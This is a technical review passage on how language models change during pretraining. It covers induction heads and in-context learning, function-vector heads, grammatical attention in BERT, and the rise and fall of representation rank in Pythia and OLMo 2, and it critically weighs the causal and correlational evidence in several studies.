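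The 34 models make the coincidence look stronger than it is, because they provide far fewer than 34 independent observations. All the models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that batch size and context length together predict when induction heads form, regardless of model size. They also found that how often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat in the data strongly affects whether the heads form. Models with similar training conditions should therefore go through the change at about the same time.

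The score also misses much of what models can do. It was about the same for a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion weights, although the larger one predicts tokens better at every position. Olsson and colleagues traced most of the larger model's advantage to the first ten tokens of a text. That advantage is already present at the 50th token, so subtracting one loss from the other cancels it out.

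### Moving the change by altering the architecture

To go beyond coincidence, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. They replaced the key at position j with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. Each key can now carry information about the preceding token, so the model no longer needs a previous-token head. If induction heads cause the rise in the score, one-layer models should now show the rise too, and two-layer models should show it earlier. Both predictions held, in comparison with control models that differed only in this respect.

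This is better evidence than a correlation because it rules out explanations that depend on the training schedule. In the small models, the learning-rate warm-up lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the window, so on timing alone the warm-up might have caused both changes. The modified models had the same warm-up, but the rise came at a different time. The result also counts against the main alternative that Olsson and colleagues consider, that the window marks when layers learn to combine their outputs, making many mechanisms possible at once. The score rose even in a one-layer model, which has no earlier attention layer to draw on. However, easier access to the preceding token could help a model in ways unrelated to induction, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

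The researchers also disabled heads one at a time in trained models. In small models without feed-forward layers, induction heads produced almost all of the in-context learning from the start of the window to the end of training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a later experiment on a small artificial task, in which 19 quantities summarise what the model has learned. Three of them grew large during training, and together they make up an induction head. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the head formed slightly sooner and training otherwise went much the same way, so on that task the head needed no other structure to form.

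The evidence is much weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their larger models and describe the evidence there as correlational. They saved checkpoints of these models at doubling intervals, at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens for most, so only one falls inside the window. With that spacing, two changes a billion tokens apart could look simultaneous. Pythia's public checkpoints were also too widely spaced, so *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained a model with 14 million weights and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000. The paper tested when the model starts to treat repeated sequences as related by checking whether its losses on them vary together as its weights vary slightly. This relation strengthened at almost the same time as the induction scores rose, though the scores started rising slightly earlier.

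### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

A second kind of intervention changes what training rewards but not the architecture. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, applied it to BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. One head might link adjectives to their nouns, for instance, connecting "old" with "dog" in "the old dog slept". Chen and colleagues measured this structure by the share of words whose grammatical parent they could identify from the attention weights alone. They measured grammatical skill with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The model is right if it scores that sentence higher.

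For each measure f, they looked for the step t at which the curve bends upwards most sharply, that is, the t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

In all three training runs, the curve for the attention measure bent before the curve for the BLiMP score. Both curves bent during a steep drop in the training loss, between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The pattern also appeared with continuous metrics, so the scoring rule does not explain it. Intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of hidden states occupies, fell for most of training but rose between the two bends.

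Chen and colleagues tested for a causal link by adding a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. The table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the model receives some extra training.

| Grammatical attention | Loss on hidden words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
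| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When the structure was suppressed, neither bend clearly appeared and the BLiMP score was lower. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability to develop, but "necessary" is too strong for the average score. Guessing gives 0.5 on BLiMP, so the suppressed models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' margin over chance. Chen and colleagues also add that the models eventually found other ways to represent some of the same abilities. The penalty damaged more than grammar, since loss and GLUE scores also got worse. A control that penalises attention between randomly chosen words would help show how much of the harm comes from restricting attention in general.

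Promoting the structure did not raise the BLiMP score, and it made everything else much worse. Among ordinary models that differed only in their random initialization, the structure's strength did not correlate with capability either. The structure apparently has to reach some threshold, beyond which more of it makes no difference. When Chen and colleagues rewarded grammatical attention, the BLiMP score began to rise before the attention measure levelled off, which fits this reading.

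The timing of the suppression also mattered. Models penalized for only the first 3,000 steps reached a slightly lower loss than ordinary models, though this advantage faded with longer training. At about step 6,000, the suppressed models adopted a different strategy, and if the penalty continued past that point, the attention structure no longer appeared suddenly after the penalty ended. Models did worst when the penalty was removed during the change of strategy. A structure's effect on a skill can therefore depend on when it forms as well as whether it forms.

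### In-context learning that fades

The studies so far cover how a skill arises, and most end once it has. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, kept training for much longer. Their transformers received eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and had to label a ninth. Three of the eight examples showed the same character as the ninth, and each character kept the same label throughout training. The model could therefore answer either by copying the label from a matching example or by memorising the labels in its weights.

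The researchers used two tests to tell the strategies apart. In the first, they gave two characters the labels 0 and 1 at random for each sequence, so only the examples in the input could help. Guessing would score 50%. In the second, none of the examples matched the final character, so only memory could help. An earlier study with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000 steps, when in-context learning was still improving. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Accuracy on the first test rose and then declined, while accuracy on the second slowly increased. The training loss fell throughout. In-context learning also faded in deeper models, with larger datasets, and when the researchers replaced the images with token vectors from the LLaMA language models.

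The loss improved steadily while in-context learning disappeared. Losing the skill did not raise the loss because training never required it, and memorised labels worked just as well. This is roughly the reverse of grokking, in which weight decay gradually removes a memorised solution. When the researchers applied a similar penalty on large weights, in-context learning lasted for as long as they trained, and memorisation faded instead. They infer that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorisation. They also suspect that the two strategies compete for space in the hidden states, because in-context learning faded more slowly in models with longer hidden-state vectors.

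Singh and colleagues did not test large language models. They found that training on many classes, or on data with many rare items, delays the decline. Natural text has both properties, which may explain why in-context learning had not been seen to fade in language models. The experiment is also limited as evidence of internal change, because it infers the two strategies from behaviour. The authors suggest that induction heads might carry out the copying, but this doesn't establish what happens to these heads as the skill fades.

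### From induction heads to function-vector heads

In language models, in-context learning can persist while the components behind it change. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming a country's capital. They then inserted this average into prompts whose examples had shuffled answers and so did not demonstrate the task. If the insertion made the right answer more probable, the head carried information about the task, and the size of the increase is its function-vector score.

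Induction heads and the heads that carry function vectors are mostly different components. In seven of the 12 models (70 million to 7 billion weights), the top 2% of heads by induction score did not overlap with the top 2% by function-vector score. But heads that scored high on one measure typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. This complicates ablation, because removing the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors.

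Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after ten worked examples, while disabling different attention heads. When they disabled induction heads but spared the strongest function-vector heads, accuracy barely fell, and in models with more than a billion weights the drop was about the same as from disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so a study of only small models could easily have overstated the role of induction heads.

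The results were different on the score that Olsson and colleagues used, which is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this score more than removing function-vector heads did. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from using the name "in-context learning" for two different measurements. Anyone claiming that an internal structure tracks "in-context learning" has to specify which measurement they mean.

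Yin and Steinhardt also measured the heads at eight training checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector scores started to climb at around step 16,000 and kept climbing to the end, as accuracy continued to improve. By then, induction scores had levelled off or begun to decline slightly. These steps are approximate because there were so few checkpoints, but the gap between the two rises is large. Induction scores therefore matched few-shot accuracy closely early in training but almost not at all later.

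Many of the eventual function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head made the reverse change. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn a better one, which then replaces it. They also consider whether these heads do both jobs, with their induction scores falling because their attention is spread over more uses. They favour the first explanation because heads with high function-vector scores and low induction scores matter a great deal by themselves. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so not all of them need to go through an induction stage.

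Induction heads are the obvious candidate for producing the early few-shot accuracy, which rose some 15,000 steps before function-vector heads became prominent. But the ablations were done on finished models, so they don't establish which heads mattered earlier in training. Disabling each kind of head at checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 16,000 would show directly whether few-shot accuracy depended first on induction heads and later on function-vector heads.

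### Removing the training signal for copying

If induction is a stepping stone, a model that never learns to copy well should struggle to learn from examples. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training models with a billion weights using Pythia's settings. For one model, Hapax, the loss ignored every token that an induction head could have predicted because it completed a pair that had already occurred in the text. The model still read these tokens, which made up 31.7% of the training data, but it was not trained to predict them.

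The method suppressed copying. At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 93.7% of the time, and the Hapax model 13.3%. A control model whose loss ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so the reduction in training signal did not cause the drop.

The Hapax model was still capable of few-shot learning. On 34 tasks in which the model must produce the answer itself, such as translating a word, it scored 19.5% on average and the ordinary model scored 20.6%. In some tasks, the right answer could appear among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such prompts, the Hapax model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. On three sentence-level tasks, the ordinary model dropped from 39.2% to 4.7%, so most of its success there had apparently come from copying. The two models acquired the skill at about the same time,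 and function-vector heads formed in the Hapax model and contributed to its performance.

The same experiment changes the interpretation of the 2022 result. In the Hapax model, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens got worse over training even as the model learned to use examples. When Şahin and colleagues computed that difference only at positions where copying could not help, the sudden rise disappeared from the ordinary model too. The 2022 result therefore largely showed a copying mechanism forming at the same time as a rise in a score that mainly reflects copying. The causal evidence from small models still holds, but it concerns a narrower skill than "in-context learning" suggests.

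This weakens the stepping-stone idea but doesn't rule it out. The Hapax model still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, and weak heads might be enough, as weak grammatical attention seems to be in BERT. The main comparison rests on one training run of each kind, plus two further runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion weights with similar results. It ended at step 19,900, soon after function-vector heads begin to grow in Pythia, so it provides little evidence about the rest of training.

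Induction heads may be needed for few-shot learning to arise but not to sustain it. There is good evidence that they don't sustain it, at least in models above a billion weights, where few-shot accuracy hardly depends on induction heads by the end of training. It is unproven that they are needed for it to arise, because the strong, sudden form of induction turned out to be unnecessary and nobody has yet tested a model with no induction at all. A flat or falling induction score late in training doesn't show that few-shot ability has stopped improving, or that the heads were irrelevant when the ability first appeared.

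## Pythia and OLMo 2 pretraining: the geometry reverses while accuracy keeps rising

On logical-deduction prompts, the collapse and recovery of RankMe that Billa found in Pythia were over by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal, Ghosh and colleagues followed RankMe through the rest of the run and also measured it in OLMo 2. They found that after the recovery, RankMe falls again as the hidden states start to use fewer directions, while the models' scores keep improving.

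### Collapse, expansion and compression

The main analysis covers five Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion weights and two OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion. The Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens and the OLMo 2 models on about 4 trillion. At each checkpoint, Li and colleagues ran 15,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens long, through the model and kept the last layer's hidden state at the last token. They calculated RankMe and the spectral decay rate α from the covariance matrix of these vectors. When the variance concentrates in fewer directions, RankMe falls and α rises.

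During the collapse, or "warmup" phase, the optimiser is still raising its learning rate, and the variance shifts rapidly onto a few dominant directions. Models write very poor text at this stage. At step 1,000, after about 5 billion tokens, OLMo 2 7B continues one prompt by repeating the word "dark" until it reaches the length limit. RankMe then grows to two or three times its earlier value in the expansion phase, and falls again in the compression phase as the variance concentrates along the leading directions. The training loss falls almost steadily throughout and does not reflect these changes in direction.

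The same pattern appears in the intermediate layers, on other collections of text, and with different numbers and lengths of passages. Li and colleagues also found it in smaller Pythia models, down to 160 million weights. But there may be more than three phases, because OLMo 2 7B shows signs of a further expansion and compression late in its much longer training run.

It is less clear how much the pattern depends on chance differences between training runs. Li and colleagues used public models and could not repeat a run from another random start, so their error bars reflect only the choice of text. The five Pythia sizes share their data and most of their training settings, so they are not five independent runs.

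### Short phrases first, trivia later

To see what the models learn in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia with a program that only counts. The program finds the longest ending of a text that also occurs in the training data, and predicts the next token from the tokens that followed it there. If the text is "the painter was born in the town of", and its longest ending in the training data is "in the town of", the program counts how often each token follows "in the town of" and ignores the earlier words.

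Li and colleagues applied this to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and calculated the rank correlation between the program's probabilities for the answers and the language model's. The matching ending was at most five tokens long in 89% of cases, so a high correlation means that the model's probabilities are close to those predicted from the last few tokens alone. They call this distributional memorisation.

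They also measured accuracy on TriviaQA itself and on SciQ, a set of science exam questions with four options each. The models received no worked examples for either. The table shows the pattern in the five larger Pythia models.

| Measure | Expansion | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | rises | falls |
| Spectral decay rate α | falls | rises |
| Match with short-phrase statistics | rises, peaks near the end | flat or slightly down |
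| SciQ accuracy | rises | rises |
| TriviaQA accuracy | little of the gain | most of the gain |

SciQ accuracy rises while RankMe increases and keeps rising while RankMe decreases, so neither direction of geometric change generally accompanies improvement. A fall in effective rank since the last checkpoint is therefore not enough to tell whether a model's SciQ accuracy is still improving, and the same is true of α.

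TriviaQA looks like a better case, because its accuracy rises suddenly at about the point where the match with short-phrase statistics levels off. Li and colleagues attribute the late rise to long-range context, which they think TriviaQA requires and SciQ does not. But "long" here means longer than the few tokens the counting program uses. A trivia question without an accompanying document is usually only a sentence or two, so the model might be improving mainly because it has stored more facts.

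The scoring method may also contribute to the difference. A model chooses among four options on SciQ but has to produce its own answers on TriviaQA. Such open questions are usually scored by exact match, which can by itself make steady improvement look late and sudden. Plotting the probability of the correct answer next to the accuracy would help separate this effect from a real change in how fast the model improves, but Li and colleagues do not do this.

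The smaller Pythia models would make a useful control. They compress too, but the TriviaQA scores cover only models with at least a billion weights. If the small models compress without learning to answer trivia questions, then compression, like the early collapse, can occur without the model learning the task. Billa found the early collapse even in a model that never learned logical deduction. Among the larger models, one could check whether those whose RankMe changes direction later also improve later on TriviaQA.

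### Why the correlations come out negative

An appendix table gives the correlation between SciQ accuracy and each geometric measure, which Li and colleagues calculated separately for each model across its checkpoints. They do not state how many checkpoints they used, so the last column gives the counts that reproduce their p-values under the standard test for a correlation.

| Model | SciQ and RankMe | SciQ and α | Checkpoints (inferred) |
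|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −0.759 | 0.810 | 20 |
| Pythia 1.4B | −0.713 | 0.668 | 20 |
| Pythia 2.8B | −0.635 | 0.694 | 20 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.885 | 0.837 | 20 |
| Pythia 12B | −0.839 | 0.836 | 20 |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.616 | 0.540 | 76 |

These figures suggest that models do better on SciQ when their hidden states use fewer directions. This is hard to reconcile with the expansion phase, when RankMe and accuracy rise together. The conflict probably arises because a single correlation poorly summarizes a curve that changes direction.

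The sign of the correlation between RankMe and accuracy depends on where RankMe's peak falls among the checkpoints, and so partly on which checkpoints the researcher chose. Suppose accuracy rises by one point at each of seven checkpoints, while RankMe, in arbitrary units, goes 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. The correlation is −0.69, close to the values in the table. If RankMe instead goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, it still rises and then falls, but the correlation is +0.69. The negative values in the table may therefore mean only that most of the checkpoints came after the peak. Any checkpoints from before or during the collapse, when accuracy was still low and RankMe may have been high, would also push the correlation in the negative direction.

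In OLMo 2 1B, the apparent trend can depend on the choice of checkpoints. RankMe correlates negatively with accuracy over the whole series, but when Li and colleagues fine-tuned a selection of the model's checkpoints, they described RankMe as increasing with longer pretraining.

The smallest p-value is about 3 in a billion, but the test treats every checkpoint as an independent observation, although each one was trained further from the one before. The results for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model may have another problem. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) reports that the files published for its steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 all load the same weights. If Li and colleagues used these files, which is unclear, three of the 20 points for that model come from the same network.

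Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational" and say that causal claims would need further work. Training settings are an alternative explanation, since the learning rate changes over the run and could affect both the geometry and the scores.

### A toy model that expands and then contracts

The paper's account of why the geometry reverses comes from a much simpler model. It has a linear feature extractor, which turns each input into a vector of d numbers, and a linear classifier, which turns that vector into one logit per token. Let F hold the feature vectors, one row per training example, and let W be the classifier's weights, so that the logits are FW. Let A hold the errors, that is, the predicted probability of each token minus 1 if it is the right token and minus 0 otherwise. If the inputs are orthogonal to each other and of unit length, gradient descent with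 learning rate η gives

dF/dt = −η A Wᵀ and dW/dt = −η Fᵀ A.

It follows that FᵀF and WWᵀ always change by the same amount. If they start out equal, they stay equal, so the features and the classifier share the same principal directions and the same strengths σᵢ along them. (These strengths are the singular values of F and W.) Each strength then changes at the rate

dσᵢ/dt = −η gᵢ σᵢ, where gᵢ = uᵢᵀ A vᵢ.

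Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the matching singular vectors for the examples and the tokens, and gᵢ measures how much of the remaining error lies along direction i. A strong direction therefore grows faster than a weak one with the same error left along it. Li and colleagues call this selection bias.

However, selection bias produces compression (a fall in RankMe) only if the strengths grow by a larger percentage along the dominant directions. If gᵢ were the same for every direction, all the strengths would grow by the same percentage, so the shares of variance and RankMe would not change. The evidence for faster growth along the dominant directions comes from a simulation of the toy model, not from the proof.

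In the simulation, some tokens are much more frequent than others. The model first separates the frequent tokens, and the feature and classifier directions line up. The features then spread out as the model becomes more confident about the frequent tokens, and RankMe rises. Finally, the rare tokens begin to separate. There are too few dimensions to give each its own direction, so the model reuses existing directions, mainly the strongest. After about 200 steps, the first eigenvalue grows faster than the second, and RankMe falls.

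Li and colleagues removed the supposed causes one at a time. When all tokens were equally frequent, RankMe rose and did not fall again. The same happened when the features had three dimensions for four tokens, enough to place the tokens at equal distances from each other, like the corners of a tetrahedron. Replacing cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, with squared error also removed the compression phase. With squared error and unequal frequencies, the model learned only about the most frequent tokens.

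Real language models meet both conditions. Word frequencies are very uneven, and OLMo 2 7B's hidden state has 4,096 numbers for a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens. The toy model is still very different from a transformer. It has no attention or context, and learning one example cannot affect its answer to another. It shows that uneven word frequencies and a narrow hidden state alone can make effective rank rise and fall.

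If that is also the cause in real models, almost any language model should go through an expansion and a compression, even one too small to perform well on any task. The toy model also suggests another explanation for the TriviaQA result. Many trivia answers are rare names, and in the simulation the model learns the rare tokens during compression, so the late gain may have little to do with long-range context. One could test this by checking whether accuracy rises earlier on questions whose answers are more common in the training data.

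### Removing the largest directions

Li and colleagues also tested which directions SciQ accuracy depends on. They deleted either the 10 or 50 highest-variance directions from the hidden states, or all the others. The table gives accuracy for four of their six models, apparently at the end of pretraining. Guessing would score 0.25.

| Model | All directions | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
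|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.199 | 0.326 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

Every model does worse than guessing with only the top 10 directions. Removing those directions barely changes accuracy, and slightly raises it in Pythia 1B, possibly because a direction with large variance can raise or lower the scores of all four options together, which doesn't change which option wins.

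Li and colleagues think the result justifies measures such as RankMe that use the whole spectrum and not just the leading directions. That is reasonable, but the result also complicates their account of compression. In the compression phase, RankMe falls because variance moves towards the leading directions. If SciQ accuracy hardly depends on the first 10 of these, much of the fall in RankMe may be unrelated to it. One could test this by deleting the top 10 directions at every checkpoint and recomputing RankMe from the rest. If the compression disappears while accuracy still rises, the two are separate developments.

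The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because keeping only the top 10 directions discards about two thousand or more, so some loss was to be expected. Keeping 10 or 50 directions from further down the spectrum would show whether the leading ones are unusually uninformative or whether no small set is enough.

### Do the phases match those in other studies?

Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025), in *Triple Phase Transitions*, also divide pretraining into three phases, but they start from a comparison with the human brain. Six people watched 8.3 hours of films and television series in an MRI scanner. The researchers fed written descriptions of the story to a language model and fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the activity at each point in the brain. Brain alignment is the correlation between the map's predictions and the activity measured during scenes not used for fitting.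 They calculated it at 28 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, 23 of an older OLMo model and 27 of LLM-jp, a Japanese and English model. Each model has about 7 billion weights.

At the same checkpoints, they measured accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, which has exam questions from 57 subjects. For OLMo 2, they also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations and correlated the activations between checkpoints.

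| Training tokens | Brain alignment | Benchmark accuracy | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 to 10 billion | rises sharply | rises sharply | follows brain alignment |
| 10 to 300 billion | declines | stagnates | follows brain alignment |
| Over 300 billion | rises slightly | rises sharply | no longer follows it closely |

Activations are very similar within each phase and change substantially between phases, even at the 300-billion-token boundary, where brain alignment changes little. Nakagi and colleagues conclude that brain alignment, internal representations and performance advance together. Their results for the middle phase don't quite fit this, since brain alignment and intrinsic dimension fall while accuracy stays the same.

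These phases do not line up with collapse, expansion and compression. Pythia is trained on only about 300 billion tokens, so its compression phase ends before the third phase begins in the models that Nakagi and colleagues studied. Both studies include OLMo 2 7B, but Li and colleagues give no token counts for the boundaries between their phases. The only point of comparison is step 1,000, at about 5 billion tokens, where they present the model's repetitive text as typical of the collapse. This step falls in Nakagi and colleagues' first phase, in which intrinsic dimension and brain alignment rise together.

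Intrinsic dimension can rise when RankMe is near its low point because the two measure different things. Nakagi and colleagues estimate intrinsic dimension from how quickly the distance to a point's neighbours grows as more neighbours are included. Doubling the number of neighbours multiplies the distance by about 1.41 on a flat sheet, but by only about 1.07 in ten dimensions. A sheet that curls through many directions still has an intrinsic dimension of two, but its RankMe can be much higher. The two groups also used different layers and different texts.

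The benchmarks add to the mismatch. Nakagi and colleagues asked for a single letter and counted only exact matches as correct. On four-option questions, a model that learns only to reply with a letter goes from zero to about 25% and stays there until it knows some of the answers. This would produce a sharp rise, a plateau and a second rise with no sudden change in knowledge. This explanation fits their description of the first phase as the point where models begin to follow the task instructions. SciQ accuracy has no such plateau in Li and colleagues' results.

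The brain measurements are also less exact than they look in the table. Nakagi and colleagues note that the timing of the shifts in particular brain regions varied between participants. This variation cannot come from the model, because they compared all participants with the same checkpoints. They also focused on later layers that changed most between checkpoints, which probably makes the boundaries look sharper, although neighbouring layers gave similar results.

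*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer match to the expansion and compression. It estimates how much information the hidden states of OLMo 2 7B contain about the input tokens and about the tokens that come next. Both quantities first increased. Later, as the training loss levelled off, the model discarded information about the input that did not help with prediction. But Conklin and colleagues report that models below 7 billion weights struggle to compress in this sense late in training, whereas Li and colleagues found a compression phase in Pythia models forty times smaller. A model's hidden states can evidently concentrate their variance in fewer directions without discarding much information about the input.

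## A test with 108 small language models: geometry follows training settings

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues trained 108 small models so that they could change training settings and check whether geometry and scores still moved together. Li and colleagues could not do this because they used public models. Kulkarni and colleagues found that effective rank depends heavily on settings such as batch size, and that it provides little information about a model's performance after accounting for those settings.

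### The models and their settings

The study mainly examines the unembedding matrix, W, which turns the final hidden state into logits. Kulkarni and colleagues computed W's effective rank from its singular values and divided it by the largest possible effective rank, so a matrix that uses all its directions equally scores 100%. This score describes the model's weights, while RankMe describes its activations on particular texts.

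The models use OLMo's design and were trained on the Pile, the text collection also used to train Pythia. They have 4 to 75 million weights, not counting embeddings, and hidden states of 64 to 768 numbers. Each of the six model sizes has 18 variants in five groups. Four groups use 8 billion tokens and vary one setting each: the batch size (the number of passages per training step), the weight decay, the learning rate, or how far the learning rate falls by the end of training. The fifth group varies the amount of text from 8 to 128 billion tokens. It also raises the batch size from 32 to 512, because 128 billion tokens in batches of 32 would take about 2 million steps.

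The default combination of settings belongs to all five groups, so unless the researchers trained models with those settings several times, there are 14 different models of each size and 84 in total.

### Five tests of the finished models

Kulkarni and colleagues measured performance as loss, not as accuracy on particular skills. They tested the models on unseen text from the Pile (in-distribution) and on programming languages (out-of-distribution). They also tested the models after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. They then fine-tuned the models on Python code or mathematical web pages and measured the loss on the new material, as well as on the Pile to see how much the models had forgotten.

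The table gives the rank correlation between the effective rank of W and each loss. A negative value means that models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss. The fine-tuning and forgetting rows are for the mathematical pages.

| Loss | Raw correlation | Adjusted for training settings |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | −0.70 | −0.13 |
| Out-of-distribution | −0.67 | −0.13 |
| In-distribution, after quantisation | −0.69 | −0.21 |
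| New material, after fine-tuning | −0.64 | −0.18 |
| Pile, after fine-tuning (forgetting) | −0.63 | −0.18 |

Of the adjusted values, only the one for quantisation is statistically distinguishable from zero. Another table in the paper gives −0.26 instead of −0.13 for in-distribution loss, but that is still weak.

Model size explains part of the raw correlation. In otherwise similar runs, effective rank rises from 49% at 4 million weights to 74% at 28 million and 85% at 75 million, while the loss falls from 6.7 to 5.0 to 4.6. But the raw correlation is still between −0.61 and −0.71 among models of the same size, so the training settings must matter too.

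The general trend has many exceptions. Among the 28-million-weight models with an in-distribution loss near 5, effective rank ranges from 40% to 80%. Among the smallest models with a loss of about 6.5, it ranges from 10% to 80%. Some high-rank models did badly, mostly those trained on little text in large batches. Some of the smallest models, trained with weak weight decay, did well with an extremely low rank. The worst models did not have the lowest ranks.

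On programming languages, a model's loss on the Pile predicted its performance almost linearly, and much better than effective rank did. Neither reliably predicted loss after fine-tuning. According to the main text, the best fine-tuned models tended to have high rank, but in the appendix, low rank more often went with better results at the three largest sizes. After fine-tuning, the models' losses on the Pile were similar whatever rank they had started with. The models with weak weight decay, which had the lowest ranks, tended to do best.

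The strongest evidence that effective rank is useful comes from quantisation. At the smallest size, models with a lower rank almost always had a higher loss after quantisation. The relation was looser at 28 million weights and inconsistent at 75 million. The small models with weak weight decay performed well before quantisation and very badly after it. Their low rank therefore indicated a weakness that their loss before quantisation did not reveal.

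### Batch size as a common cause

Batch size affects both the effective rank of W and the loss, so it can make the two correlate even if neither affects the other, which is called confounding. With 8 billion training tokens, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the effective rank, especially in the smaller models, while the loss first fell and then rose. A higher rank therefore went with a lower loss between small and medium batches, but this relationship reversed between medium and very large ones.

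Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that frequent tokens dominate the gradients in small batches. Their repeated updates push the rows of W in similar directions, which lowers the rank. Large batches average over more tokens and weaken this effect.

The number of training steps probably also contributes. Each passage has 2,048 tokens, so training on 8 billion tokens takes about 122,000 steps with batches of 32 passages, but only about 7,600 with batches of 512. A random matrix of W's shape has nearly equal singular values, so its effective rank is close to 100%. With fewer steps, W may still have a high effective rank because it has not moved far from its random start.

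The other settings affect rank and loss in different ways.

| Change in training | Effective rank of W | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight decay | rises | worse in the two smallest sizes, better in larger ones up to a point |
| Different learning rate | changes little | changes a lot |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak, not near zero | rises | gets worse |
| More text, in larger batches | rises | improves |

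The last row supports the idea that a high rank accompanies good performance. It doesn't show that more text raises the rank, because batch size also changed in this group, and larger batches raise the rank on their own.

Adjusting for the settings cannot by itself show that rank is unimportant. If batch size affected the loss only by changing the rank, adjusting for batch size would remove the variation in rank that affected the loss, and the remaining correlation would be weak even though rank was the cause. The result also depends on the method of adjustment. When the researchers removed the effects of model size and token budget with a linear regression, the correlation with in-distribution loss weakened to −0.21. When they used a fitted scaling law instead, it was −0.72, no weaker than the raw value, so the law probably accounted for little of the variation.

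The separate experiments are more convincing. Keeping the learning rate high at the end of training raised both the rank and the loss, and other changes to the learning rate altered the loss a lot but barely changed the rank. Neither result is likely if effective rank largely determines performance.

### Why small Pythia models get worse late in training

Small Pythia models had seemed to be good evidence that a collapse in rank harms performance. These models get worse late in training, which researchers call saturation. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, compared the best and final checkpoints of the model with 160 million weights. Accuracy fell from 79.6% to 73.4% on SciQ and from 40.3% to 38% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word.

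For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with different random starts and data orders. Typical accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except the largest, so the decline is not the result of one unlucky run.

Godey and colleagues found that the singular values of W in the small models gradually became more equal during training, so its effective rank rose. Then the largest singular value suddenly grew relative to the others, and the effective rank fell. At about the same time, the loss rose and the hidden states at the last layer began to point in similar directions. Godey and colleagues list the model with 410 million weights among those whose loss rises, but it did not show the same change in W or in the hidden states.

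Their explanation starts from the length of the hidden state. A table of logits with one row per context and one column per token is the product of the hidden states and W, so its rank cannot exceed the number of entries in a hidden state. If the correct probabilities require a higher rank, the model can't reproduce them exactly. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. To measure its effect, Godey and colleagues froze several pretrained models and trained new unembedding matrices with a restricted rank. Performance became noticeably worse when the rank was below about 1,000, regardless of model size.

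This is good evidence that a narrow output layer limits performance, but it doesn't explain why performance would decline. The hidden state has the same number of dimensions throughout training, and a fixed limit should make the loss level off rather than rise.

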